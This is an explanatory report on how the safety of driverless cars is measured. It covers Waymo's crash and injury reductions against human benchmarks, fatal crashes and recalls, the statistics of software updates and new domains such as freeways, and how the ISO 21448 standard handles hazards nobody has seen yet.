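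This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. If the human crash rate there were 3.6 times lower, as the IIHS figure implies, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all areas would fall from 82% to 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 57%. For serious injuries, the same change to the San Francisco rate would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. The percentages depend on the benchmark, but Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver under all of these versions.

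The IIHS study is only partly independent of Waymo. The researchers judged the crashes themselves, but they took the mileage from Waymo, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Jang, who used a language model to classify similar reports, found that the descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form. About 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report to the police because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

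### Better drivers, newer cars and empty seats

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right comparison. Streetsblog USA argues in the title of its article that this standard is much too low. Koopman's warning about flattering benchmarks also applies, although excluding freeways and weighting by location partly address it. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

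Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving. It also says that a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records. In simulations, it does compare its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger.

This objection is limited because the reduction is so large. To match an 82% reduction, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Some may be that good, and Waymo's advantage over careful drivers in general would be much smaller than 82%, but the police data cannot show how large it is.

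Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and occupant protection. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to examine this by comparing liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to Waymo. By those figures, drivers of newer cars had very roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall, so the age of the car can explain only a small part of the difference. The study had not completed peer review. An earlier peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

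Another advantage is that a driverless taxi often has nobody inside. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. About 81% of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers in the Waymo. Jang finds a similar pattern across all companies that report to NHTSA. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless vehicle and 66% of those involving only human drivers. Leaving out the empty vehicles raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap.

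This does not explain most of Waymo's record. The cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, though Teoh and colleagues point out that driverless taxis could erase it by increasing traffic.

### Involvement and fault

All these comparisons except the insurance claims count every crash involving the vehicle, and many of Waymo's crashes begin with a mistake by someone else. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.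 Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they examined.

Counting every crash that involves a Waymo can make the company look responsible for harm its cars didn't cause. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved across the road and struck a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo rates a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this one should count as serious in the next update.

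The same rule can also miss crashes that a Waymo helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because the human benchmark is based on police records, which do not count a vehicle that nothing hit. This applies the same rule to Waymos and human drivers, but if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison would not show it. Understanding AI finds that when Waymos contributed to a crash, they had nearly always been too cautious, for instance by stopping where other drivers did not expect it.

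Fault is harder to count than involvement in a crash, because the police and the courts decide it case by case and the first account usually comes from the operator. Jang tested how much that account can influence a reader by having a language model read the companies' descriptions. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the coded fields in the federal data, the automated vehicle struck the other one. Insurance claims are a partial alternative, because people generally claim against the party they hold responsible. Waymo's reductions in claims are at least as large as its reductions in crashes, which suggests that its cars are in fewer crashes and also cause fewer.

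### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. For now, it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The Waymo system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the system avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But the sample contained only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal a fatal mistake that only an automated vehicle would make.

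Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes within the areas and period that its figures cover. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty, stopped Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car hit him and drove off, and he died in hospital.

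The IIHS study provides a better benchmark for these two cases than the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways. Human drivers in the study's four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

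Waymo's two fatal crashes are a third of the six expected at the human rate, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. A fleet with the human rate would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval for Waymo runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. The human benchmark may also be too high for the streets Waymo uses, because people are less likely to die in low-speed crashes. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

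Each further death also lengthens the test. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need 286 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles, and it has probably passed that total at some point since June. With three, it would need 352 million. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's figures, so whether this death counts depends on rules that an evaluator should have set before the test.

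An evaluator who counts only deaths that a Waymo caused might start from zero, since neither account of the two earlier crashes attributes the crash to the Waymo. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would then be 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark would also have to exclude crashes that other people caused. If we assume that human drivers were responsible for half of the fatal crashes they were in, their rate would also be 1.1, and the record would be just enough to show that Waymo is no worse. If their share were lower, the record would not settle the question.

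Serious crashes have fallen by 95%, but deaths may not have fallen as much. Under Waymo's rules, both fatal crashes count among its three serious ones, whereas combining the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks suggests that only about one in ten serious crashes with human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to establish a different pattern, but they do not support assuming the same reduction in deaths either.

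### Other companies

Outsiders can make these calculations only for Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that Waymo alone publishes its driverless miles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate its crash rate without its mileage.

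Crash reports can also be incomplete. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, record whether a human was supervising, and stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions.

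Jang compares types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes, human-driven vehicles strike another vehicle as often as they are struck. Driverless vehicles strike another vehicle about once for every eight times they are struck. Without Waymo, the ratio of striking to being struck is about one to seven, but there are so few crashes that it could be anywhere from zero to almost one to two. A fleet can have a low ratio because it rarely hits others or because it is often hit, for example when its cars brake abruptly, so the ratio can't show whether the fleet crashes more or less than human drivers do.

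These studies provide no driverless crash rate for Tesla, whose robotaxi service began in 2025, after the period that IIHS examined. The crash rate for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars cannot be used as one, because a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so a low rate partly reflects that person's attention. NHTSA's reporting system does not cover driving in China by Chinese operators such as Baidu, and Waymo's results are not evidence of how safe those operators' vehicles are.

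A smaller company could make a case about injuries with just over two million miles, rather than hundreds of millions. That is the distance needed for a test that allows three injury crashes, given Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. A fleet with an 80% lower rate would have a 93% chance of passing. For any company that has already driven that far, the obstacle is that its mileage hasn't been published.

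## When does a good record stop applying to the next mile?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a record of what its cars have already done. Using them to predict the next mile assumes that the system is unchanged and that the next mile resembles the earlier ones. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, calls this a stationary world and points out that the real one isn't. Manufacturers keep updating their software, and conditions vary with the season, the city and the number of automated vehicles on the road. The mileage formulas also treat each mile as an independent trial, although every car in a fleet may run the same program.

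### Does the count restart with each software release?

On the strictest view, any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes this view, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took a similar position.

A Waymo recall in December 2025 shows how a software update can make a good driving record less relevant to the next mile. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for this, but no collisions. Miles driven before the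 release could not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only when the new prediction method was combined with the older feature.

The strict view makes claims about deaths almost impossible to prove. Suppose a company drives 100 million miles every six months, as Waymo did in early 2026, and releases new software every three months. Each release then drives about 50 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Restarting the count is much less of a problem for injuries, because the test that allows three injury crashes takes about two million miles, which such a fleet drives in four days.

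Waymo's published totals instead pool the miles from every release. The reduction in injury crashes has held steady as the miles accumulated, which is good evidence that updates have not usually made the cars much worse. But a pooled rate changes slowly after a bad release. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, Waymo's overall rate would rise by less than 4%.

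Strigini finds it absurd to treat an upgraded vehicle as having no experience, but it is hard to say how much the old miles should count. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in risk and gives each version its own effect on the crash rate. About 99% of the public crash records carry the same version label, so outsiders cannot reliably measure how those effects differ from one version to the next.

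### Building confidence in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask how confident an assessor can be that the fleet will get through its next period of driving without a mishap, rather than whether its fatality rate is below one in 100 million miles. Strigini calls the method "bootstrapping" confidence.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before the first drive that the vehicle is so safe that mishaps practically never happen. Call this prior confidence θ. Otherwise, the vehicle has λ mishaps a year, and λ is unknown. After one vehicle-year without a mishap, the probability that the next five vehicle-years will also pass without one is

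P = [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−6λ)] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ)]

A vehicle with a large λ would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a small λ will probably get through the next five years without one too. The worst case is a rate in between, about one mishap every 2.7 years. It gives a 94% probability of no mishap in the next five years, close to the 94.5% in Strigini's example.

The company can therefore run five cars for another year. If they have no mishap, the six vehicle-years so far support 30 more, and if those are also free of mishaps, the total of 36 supports another 180. The fleet can grow exponentially with the same confidence in each new stage, or more slowly with rising confidence. Salako and Muhammad say the purpose is to contain the risk early on, while evidence from safe operation accumulates.

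Most of the 94% comes from the prior belief. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the chance of five more years without a mishap would be only one in six. The method therefore needs strong evidence about the design before the first drive, and such evidence is hard to find for learned components. The company also has to monitor its vehicles closely enough to notice every mishap. Strigini adds that the method cannot give a strong guarantee for the fleet's whole life, and that the manufacturer may still be badly wrong and have to ground its vehicles.

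An update interrupts this sequence unless the assessor can show that the new version is no worse. A cautious company would start again with a few cars, but a small first stage can miss a fault that appears only in unusual situations. Waymo's August 2025 release did not reach most of its fleet until mid-September, and the first school-bus event the company knows of came after that, on 22 September.

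### From city streets to freeways

A fleet that has never driven in snow has no snow miles to count as n in the 3/n bound, so its record puts no upper limit on its failure rate in snow. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes does not apply to freeway driving.

Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that in April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo halted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began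 using freeways again on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that public rides were returning by late July.

The repairs were not enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in other states (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

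Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports the company's statement in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure doesn't separate freeways from other roads, so it can't show how often the cars failed at freeway zones. At 10,000 a day, they would have met about 380,000 zones of all kinds between 11 April and 18 May, and the 13 wrongful entries on freeways amount to one in 29,000. If only 1% of the zones were on freeways, the cars would have failed at about one freeway zone in 290.

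An old record can count for more when the new conditions seem no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the habit of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it. They extend conservative Bayesian inference, which works from partial prior beliefs, to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with unchanged software. In their example, hazardous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about whether summer is worse in some unexpected way. A move from city streets to freeways would usually justify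 less confidence, since speeds are much higher.

Insurers face a similar problem when they set prices for a new city. Jang uses credibility theory, an insurance method that estimates a city's crash rate from its own record and the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (average rate)

The weight Z on a city's own record rises with the miles driven there. Jang's data cover 648 Waymo crashes of every severity in four cities, or 5.59 per million miles. Austin had 10.15 per million over only 7 million miles, so its weight is 0.12 and its estimate is 6.1 per million. Phoenix had 2.90 per million over 47 million miles, so its weight is 0.46 and its estimate is 4.4. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, models that allowed crash rates to differ by city did far better than a single overall rate.

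Forecasts for new cities work less well. Jang trained a neural network to measure how similar cities are, using road layouts, population and human crash data. By this measure, Boston is most like San Francisco, where Waymo had 6.98 crashes per million miles, yet the median forecast for Boston is 1.18. The formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, and the version in nearly all the records multiplies the fitted rate by about six. Including that effect would raise Boston's forecast to roughly 7. Jang also estimates that about 12 cities would be needed to show that this similarity measure beats a simpler one. He acknowledges that the measure may miss hazards specific to automated vehicles, including construction zones.

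A company can also keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. Such restrictions make the old record more relevant, provided the company can predict where the danger will be. A month later, Waymo paused service in Atlanta after several of its cars met floodwater there.

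### A long list of rare events

Even if its software and streets stay the same, a fleet will meet new situations. Koopman argues that these surprises may be of very many types, each improbable. If so, fixing each type after it appears will barely reduce the total number of surprises.

Suppose two fleets each meet ten surprises per million miles that their software cannot handle. The first fleet's surprises come from 10 types, each of which occurs once per million miles. The second fleet's come from 10,000 types, each of which occurs once per billion miles. Engineers permanently fix each type the first time it appears. If there are N types and each occurs r times per mile, the expected rate of surprises after n miles is

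N × r × e^(−rn)

| Miles driven | Surprises per million miles, 10 types | Surprises per million miles, 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 9.99 |
| 10 million | 0.0005 | 9.9 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 9.0 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 3.7 |

After 100 million miles, the second fleet's engineers have fixed about 950 types of surprise, but the rate of surprises has fallen by less than 10%. Reducing it by 95% would take 3 billion miles. Confirming on the road that even one of those fixes worked would take just as many miles, so the engineers would have to check it in simulation or on a test track.

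Real surprises are unlikely to be equally rare. With a mixture of common and rare types, progress would be rapid at first and slow later, much like the repair histories that Littlewood and Strigini studied. One change can also deal with many types at once. A car that reliably stops for any large solid object doesn't need separate fixes for sofas, ladders and fallen trees. The argument also concerns only how quickly repairs reduce the danger, not its size. If few surprises cause harm, a fleet can be safer than human drivers while thousands of types remain.

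How often surprises repeat gives some indication of how long the list is. If no type has been fixed yet, 20 surprises drawn from 10 equally common types must include repeats, while 20 drawn from 10,000 such types have only a 2% chance of including one. CBS News lists Waymo's troubles with flooded streets, school buses, construction zones, a power cut and Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco. We would expect that variety if Koopman's argument is right, but five kinds of trouble are too few to establish it. Waymo's cars also kept having trouble in construction zones after the company had tried to fix it, which suggests a different problem.

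### One program in every car

A fault in a program shared by a fleet can affect many cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. In all three recall reports, the estimated share of vehicles with the defect is 100%. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on the same day, as did the seven in the Bay Area.

This weakens what a clean record can prove. If failures come in groups of k, a fleet that has driven n miles without a failure has shown only that groups are rare. The upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is then

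3k / n

After 275 million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles if deaths occur one at a time, but 7.6 if a shared fault causes them seven at a time.

Miles are the wrong measure of exposure to an event that affects a whole city. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A fleet might drive 100 million miles in a city and experience only one large power cut. That is a sample size of one, and adding cars would not increase it. The earlier calculation that 10,000 cars could finish a 435-million-mile test in ten weeks has the same weakness, because ten weeks of summer driving may include no snow and no power cut.

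Treating ordinary injury crashes as independent is still a reasonable approximation, because most of Waymo's begin with another driver's mistake, and those mistakes are largely unrelated. The assumption is much less safe for a rare disaster that a software fault could cause in many cars at once, and a mileage record is also least likely to include that kind of event.

Because its cars share a program, a company can also repair all of them quickly. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to all 3,791 affected vehicles within a day, and installed the school-bus repair in all 3,067 vehicles that needed it between 5 and 17 November 2025.

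## How does ISO 21448 treat hazards nobody has seen yet?

Waymo could fix its problems with school buses, floods and construction zones only after its cars had met them on public roads. ISO 21448 is an international standard for finding such problems before release, and for arguing that the ones still undiscovered are rare enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers functions that rely on sensors and complex algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. Compliance is voluntary, but Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, report that under German rules for self-driving vehicles, compliance is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

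### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a broken camera, a corrupted memory chip or a programming error. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as specified. But a camera and a neural network can both work exactly as built, with no fault for engineers to find, and still miss a pedestrian.

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do that can lead to a hazardous reaction. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off that reaction. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made it misread the sign.

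Low sun can start a similar chain. A car might be driving west at 30 mph shortly before sunset when a pedestrian crosses ahead. The car's network normally detects pedestrians 40 metres away, and the car needs about 18 metres to stop, including half a second before the brakes act. With the sun shining into the camera, the network detects this pedestrian only at 15 metres. The car brakes as designed but hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph. The triggering condition is the low sun, the functional insufficiency is the network's poor detection in glare, and the hazardous behaviour is late braking.

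The specification may also have contributed. If it required detection at 40 metres but did not mention glare, the developers may never have collected training images with the sun shining into the camera. ISO acknowledges that engineers could regard such weaknesses as a kind of systematic fault, but these weaknesses need different remedies. Replacing the camera with another of the same type would not help, but adding radar or driving more slowly in glare might.

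### From specification to field monitoring

The developer first specifies what the function should do, where it should work and what its sensors cannot do. The hazard analysis then considers what would happen if the vehicle behaved badly, for instance by braking late or for no reason. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the developer may set a behaviour aside only if every hazard it creates is harmless or generally controllable. Late braking for a pedestrian is neither, so the developer must set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable. The criterion might require the function to prevent more harm than it causes, or to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.

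Engineers next search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts triggering conditions into five groups: the environment (such as low sun), the road infrastructure, communication problems and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. Before moving on, the developer must show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to particular road users, such as people in wheelchairs.

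If the design is not good enough, engineers can improve the sensors, restrict where the function works, hand control to a driver or guard against foreseeable misuse. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis. Once the design seems acceptable, they plan the tests. For known scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing in low sun, they test perception, planning and braking separately and then the whole vehicle. For unknown scenarios, they rely on methods such as long drives in real traffic, which may reveal problems nobody anticipated.

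The developer then reviews all the evidence and decides whether to recommend release. After release, it monitors the fleet, partly to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

### The four areas

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether anyone knows about them and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
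| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the car stops in time | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in low sun and the car brakes late |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered the situation, but the car handles it safely | Area 3: nobody has considered the situation, and the car behaves dangerously |

Low sun belongs to area 3 until someone discovers the problem with glare. It then moves to area 2, and to area 1 once the problem is fixed. A general improvement, such as a second type of sensor, can also make the car safe in situations nobody has considered, which moves them from area 3 to area 4.

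*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) emphasises that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Size is therefore no better a guide to danger than a count of faults, so developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low.

### From acceptable risk to test miles

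An acceptance criterion limits the risk, and a validation target is the test result that would show that the vehicle stays within the limit. One of the standard's annexes derives such a target for an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, so that the car behind may run into it. If A is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of needless braking is

R = A / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

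P₁ is the probability that braking happens where it could cause harm, for example with another car close behind. P₂ is the probability that the driver behind cannot avoid a collision, and P₃ is the probability that the collision is severe enough to count. The annex then applies the zero-failure test, treating needless braking as the failure, so the required distance at 95% confidence is about 3/R.

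Suppose the limit is one injury per 10 million miles. When the car brakes needlessly, another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 25% of the collisions cause an injury. One needless braking in 200 then injures someone, so the acceptable rate is one needless braking per 50,000 miles. At 95% confidence, a test that counts needless braking takes 150,000 miles, which a carmaker can drive before release, while a test that counts injuries takes 30 million.

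The same method gives a much longer test for an automated car that brakes late for pedestrians. This example assumes that late braking may cause at most 1.09 deaths per billion miles, a tenth of the human rate for all road deaths in 2013. If half of the pedestrians get out of the way and one collision in ten is fatal, braking late kills someone one time in 20. The car may then brake late at most once every 46 million miles, and the test requires 137 million miles without late braking. Counting late braking instead of deaths makes the test 20 times shorter, but Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would still need more than six years to complete it.

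The developer also chooses the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard uses 67% in its example and sets no minimum. At 67%, the distance required for late braking falls to 51 million miles, but a car exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of passing. Betschinske and colleagues report that raising the confidence level from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6, though the zero-failure formula gives 4.2.

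Putze and colleagues identify three problems with the annex's derivation. One is that it considers a single hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In their example, ice falls from a truck and hits an automated car. This may happen because the car was following too closely or because it swerved badly. If ten such chains each used the whole allowance, the total risk could be ten times the limit. They therefore add up all the known chains:

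P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

T is the triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour, E the hazardous event in which it endangers someone, and H the harm.

Each probability in this sum depends on all the earlier steps in its chain, but the annex leaves some of those steps out. Low sun that makes the emergency braking system brake needlessly may also dazzle the driver behind, and an average figure for how often drivers avoid a collision would then be too optimistic.

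Putze and colleagues also object that the annex treats the probabilities as already known from field data. An automated car's choice of route affects how often it follows trucks, so its developer has to measure or justify these probabilities for that car. Betschinske and colleagues accept that some cases need extra terms but consider the method ready to use if developers check and document its assumptions. Checking and documenting them is easier for an emergency braking system, which intervenes only briefly, than for a system that drives continuously.

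The corrected formula still covers only harm from chains that someone has identified. Area 3 consists of the others.

### What can shorten the test?

The standard allows developers to reduce the target by using knowledge from similar systems, by giving a vehicle redundant channels that do not fail together, or by choosing test routes where trouble is more likely. They can also divide the failure rate into two parts:

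rate of late braking = rate of the triggering condition × probability of late braking when it occurs

If the car meets a crossing pedestrian in low sun once every 10,000 miles, it can brake late in about one of 4,600 such encounters and stay within the limit of one late braking in 46 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this takes nearly 14,000 encounters without a failure. Meeting that many on the road would still take 137 million miles, but testers could stage them on a track or replay recordings. The encounter rate and the failure rate per encounter are both estimates, and the standard adds their error probabilities. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer could use 97.5% for each estimate, which raises the number of encounters to about 17,000.

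This shortens the test only for known triggering conditions, because testers cannot stage a condition nobody has thought of. Success in one condition also may not apply to another, so a good result in low sun is weak evidence about fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies object detection with laser scanners, finds no earlier work among the studies it reviews on whether a system that meets its target under one triggering condition also meets it under another.

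Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for converting knowledge from similar systems into a number of miles. They recommend treating all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, which gives the same distance as the annex's formula. Jeffreys' prior, a different starting assumption that many statisticians regard as neutral, gives more weight to rates near zero. It would cut the 137-million-mile test to 88 million miles without any new evidence about the car.

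Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten the test and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in the evidence for them. They concluded that no alternative can fully replace road driving. The car supplier Continental funded the study and employed two of its authors. A supplier would benefit from shorter tests, so Continental's commercial interest does not explain this conclusion.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

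A catalogue of scenarios does not show how much of area 3 remains. Zhao and colleagues point out that even if testers cover everything in their catalogue, the remaining risk is still unknown and there is no accepted rule for when to stop. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk, but finds no figures in it for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

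Statisticians have a partial solution from studies of language and wildlife. A biologist who catches 1,000 butterflies, many of them the only one of their species in the sample, can expect to find more new species. If nearly every species has turned up many times, few are probably missing. Good–Turing estimation makes this precise. If a sample contains n observations, and n₁ types appear exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is about

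n₁ / n

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning. It also extends the estimate to situations that appear in the data too few times for reliable performance, because a learned component may need many examples of a situation to handle it well.

The two invented fleets used earlier to illustrate Koopman's argument show how useful the estimate could be. Each meets ten surprises per million miles, but the surprises come from 10 types in one fleet and 10,000 in the other. After 100 million miles, each fleet has met about 1,000 surprises, provided that engineers keep counting a type after they have repaired it. In the first fleet, every type has appeared about 100 times and none only once, so the estimated rate of new types is practically zero. In the second, about 905 types have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 905 new surprises per 100 million miles, or about nine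 per million, which matches the true rate. The engineers can therefore tell that most of the danger remains, even though they don't know what the missing types are.

But the estimate requires a great deal of driving to establish very low rates. If only one type of surprise has appeared exactly once in 100 million miles, the estimated rate of new types is one per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths with human drivers. Engineers can count surprises that hurt nobody, so they collect data faster than they would by counting deaths, but they then need to know how many of the surprises would be fatal.

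The result also depends on how engineers define a type. A single category for all construction zones will soon appear many times, but if engineers separate zones by the arrangement of cones, signs and workers, most types may appear only once. Neither count includes surprises that nobody notices, such as a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect but happens to pass at a safe distance.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes a statistical search for some of these hidden problems. If the model already includes every important condition, about 5% of scenes should look abnormal by chance at a 5% significance level. If more do, engineers using the method infer that the model is missing a triggering condition. They need enough examples to notice the excess, so the method suits frequent perception errors better than a condition that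 occurs once in millions of miles.

If the list of rare triggering conditions is as long as Koopman suggests, finding enough of them to be highly confident in a vehicle's safety may cost too much, even if the vehicle is safe enough to release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this objection to an earlier version of the standard. It describes both repeated improvement during development and monitoring after release as essential.

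### What the newer documents add for machine learning

ISO 21448 identifies machine learning as an area where functional insufficiencies are especially relevant. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with learned components in more detail. It covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that their remaining risk is acceptable. It also has a section on how to combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments.

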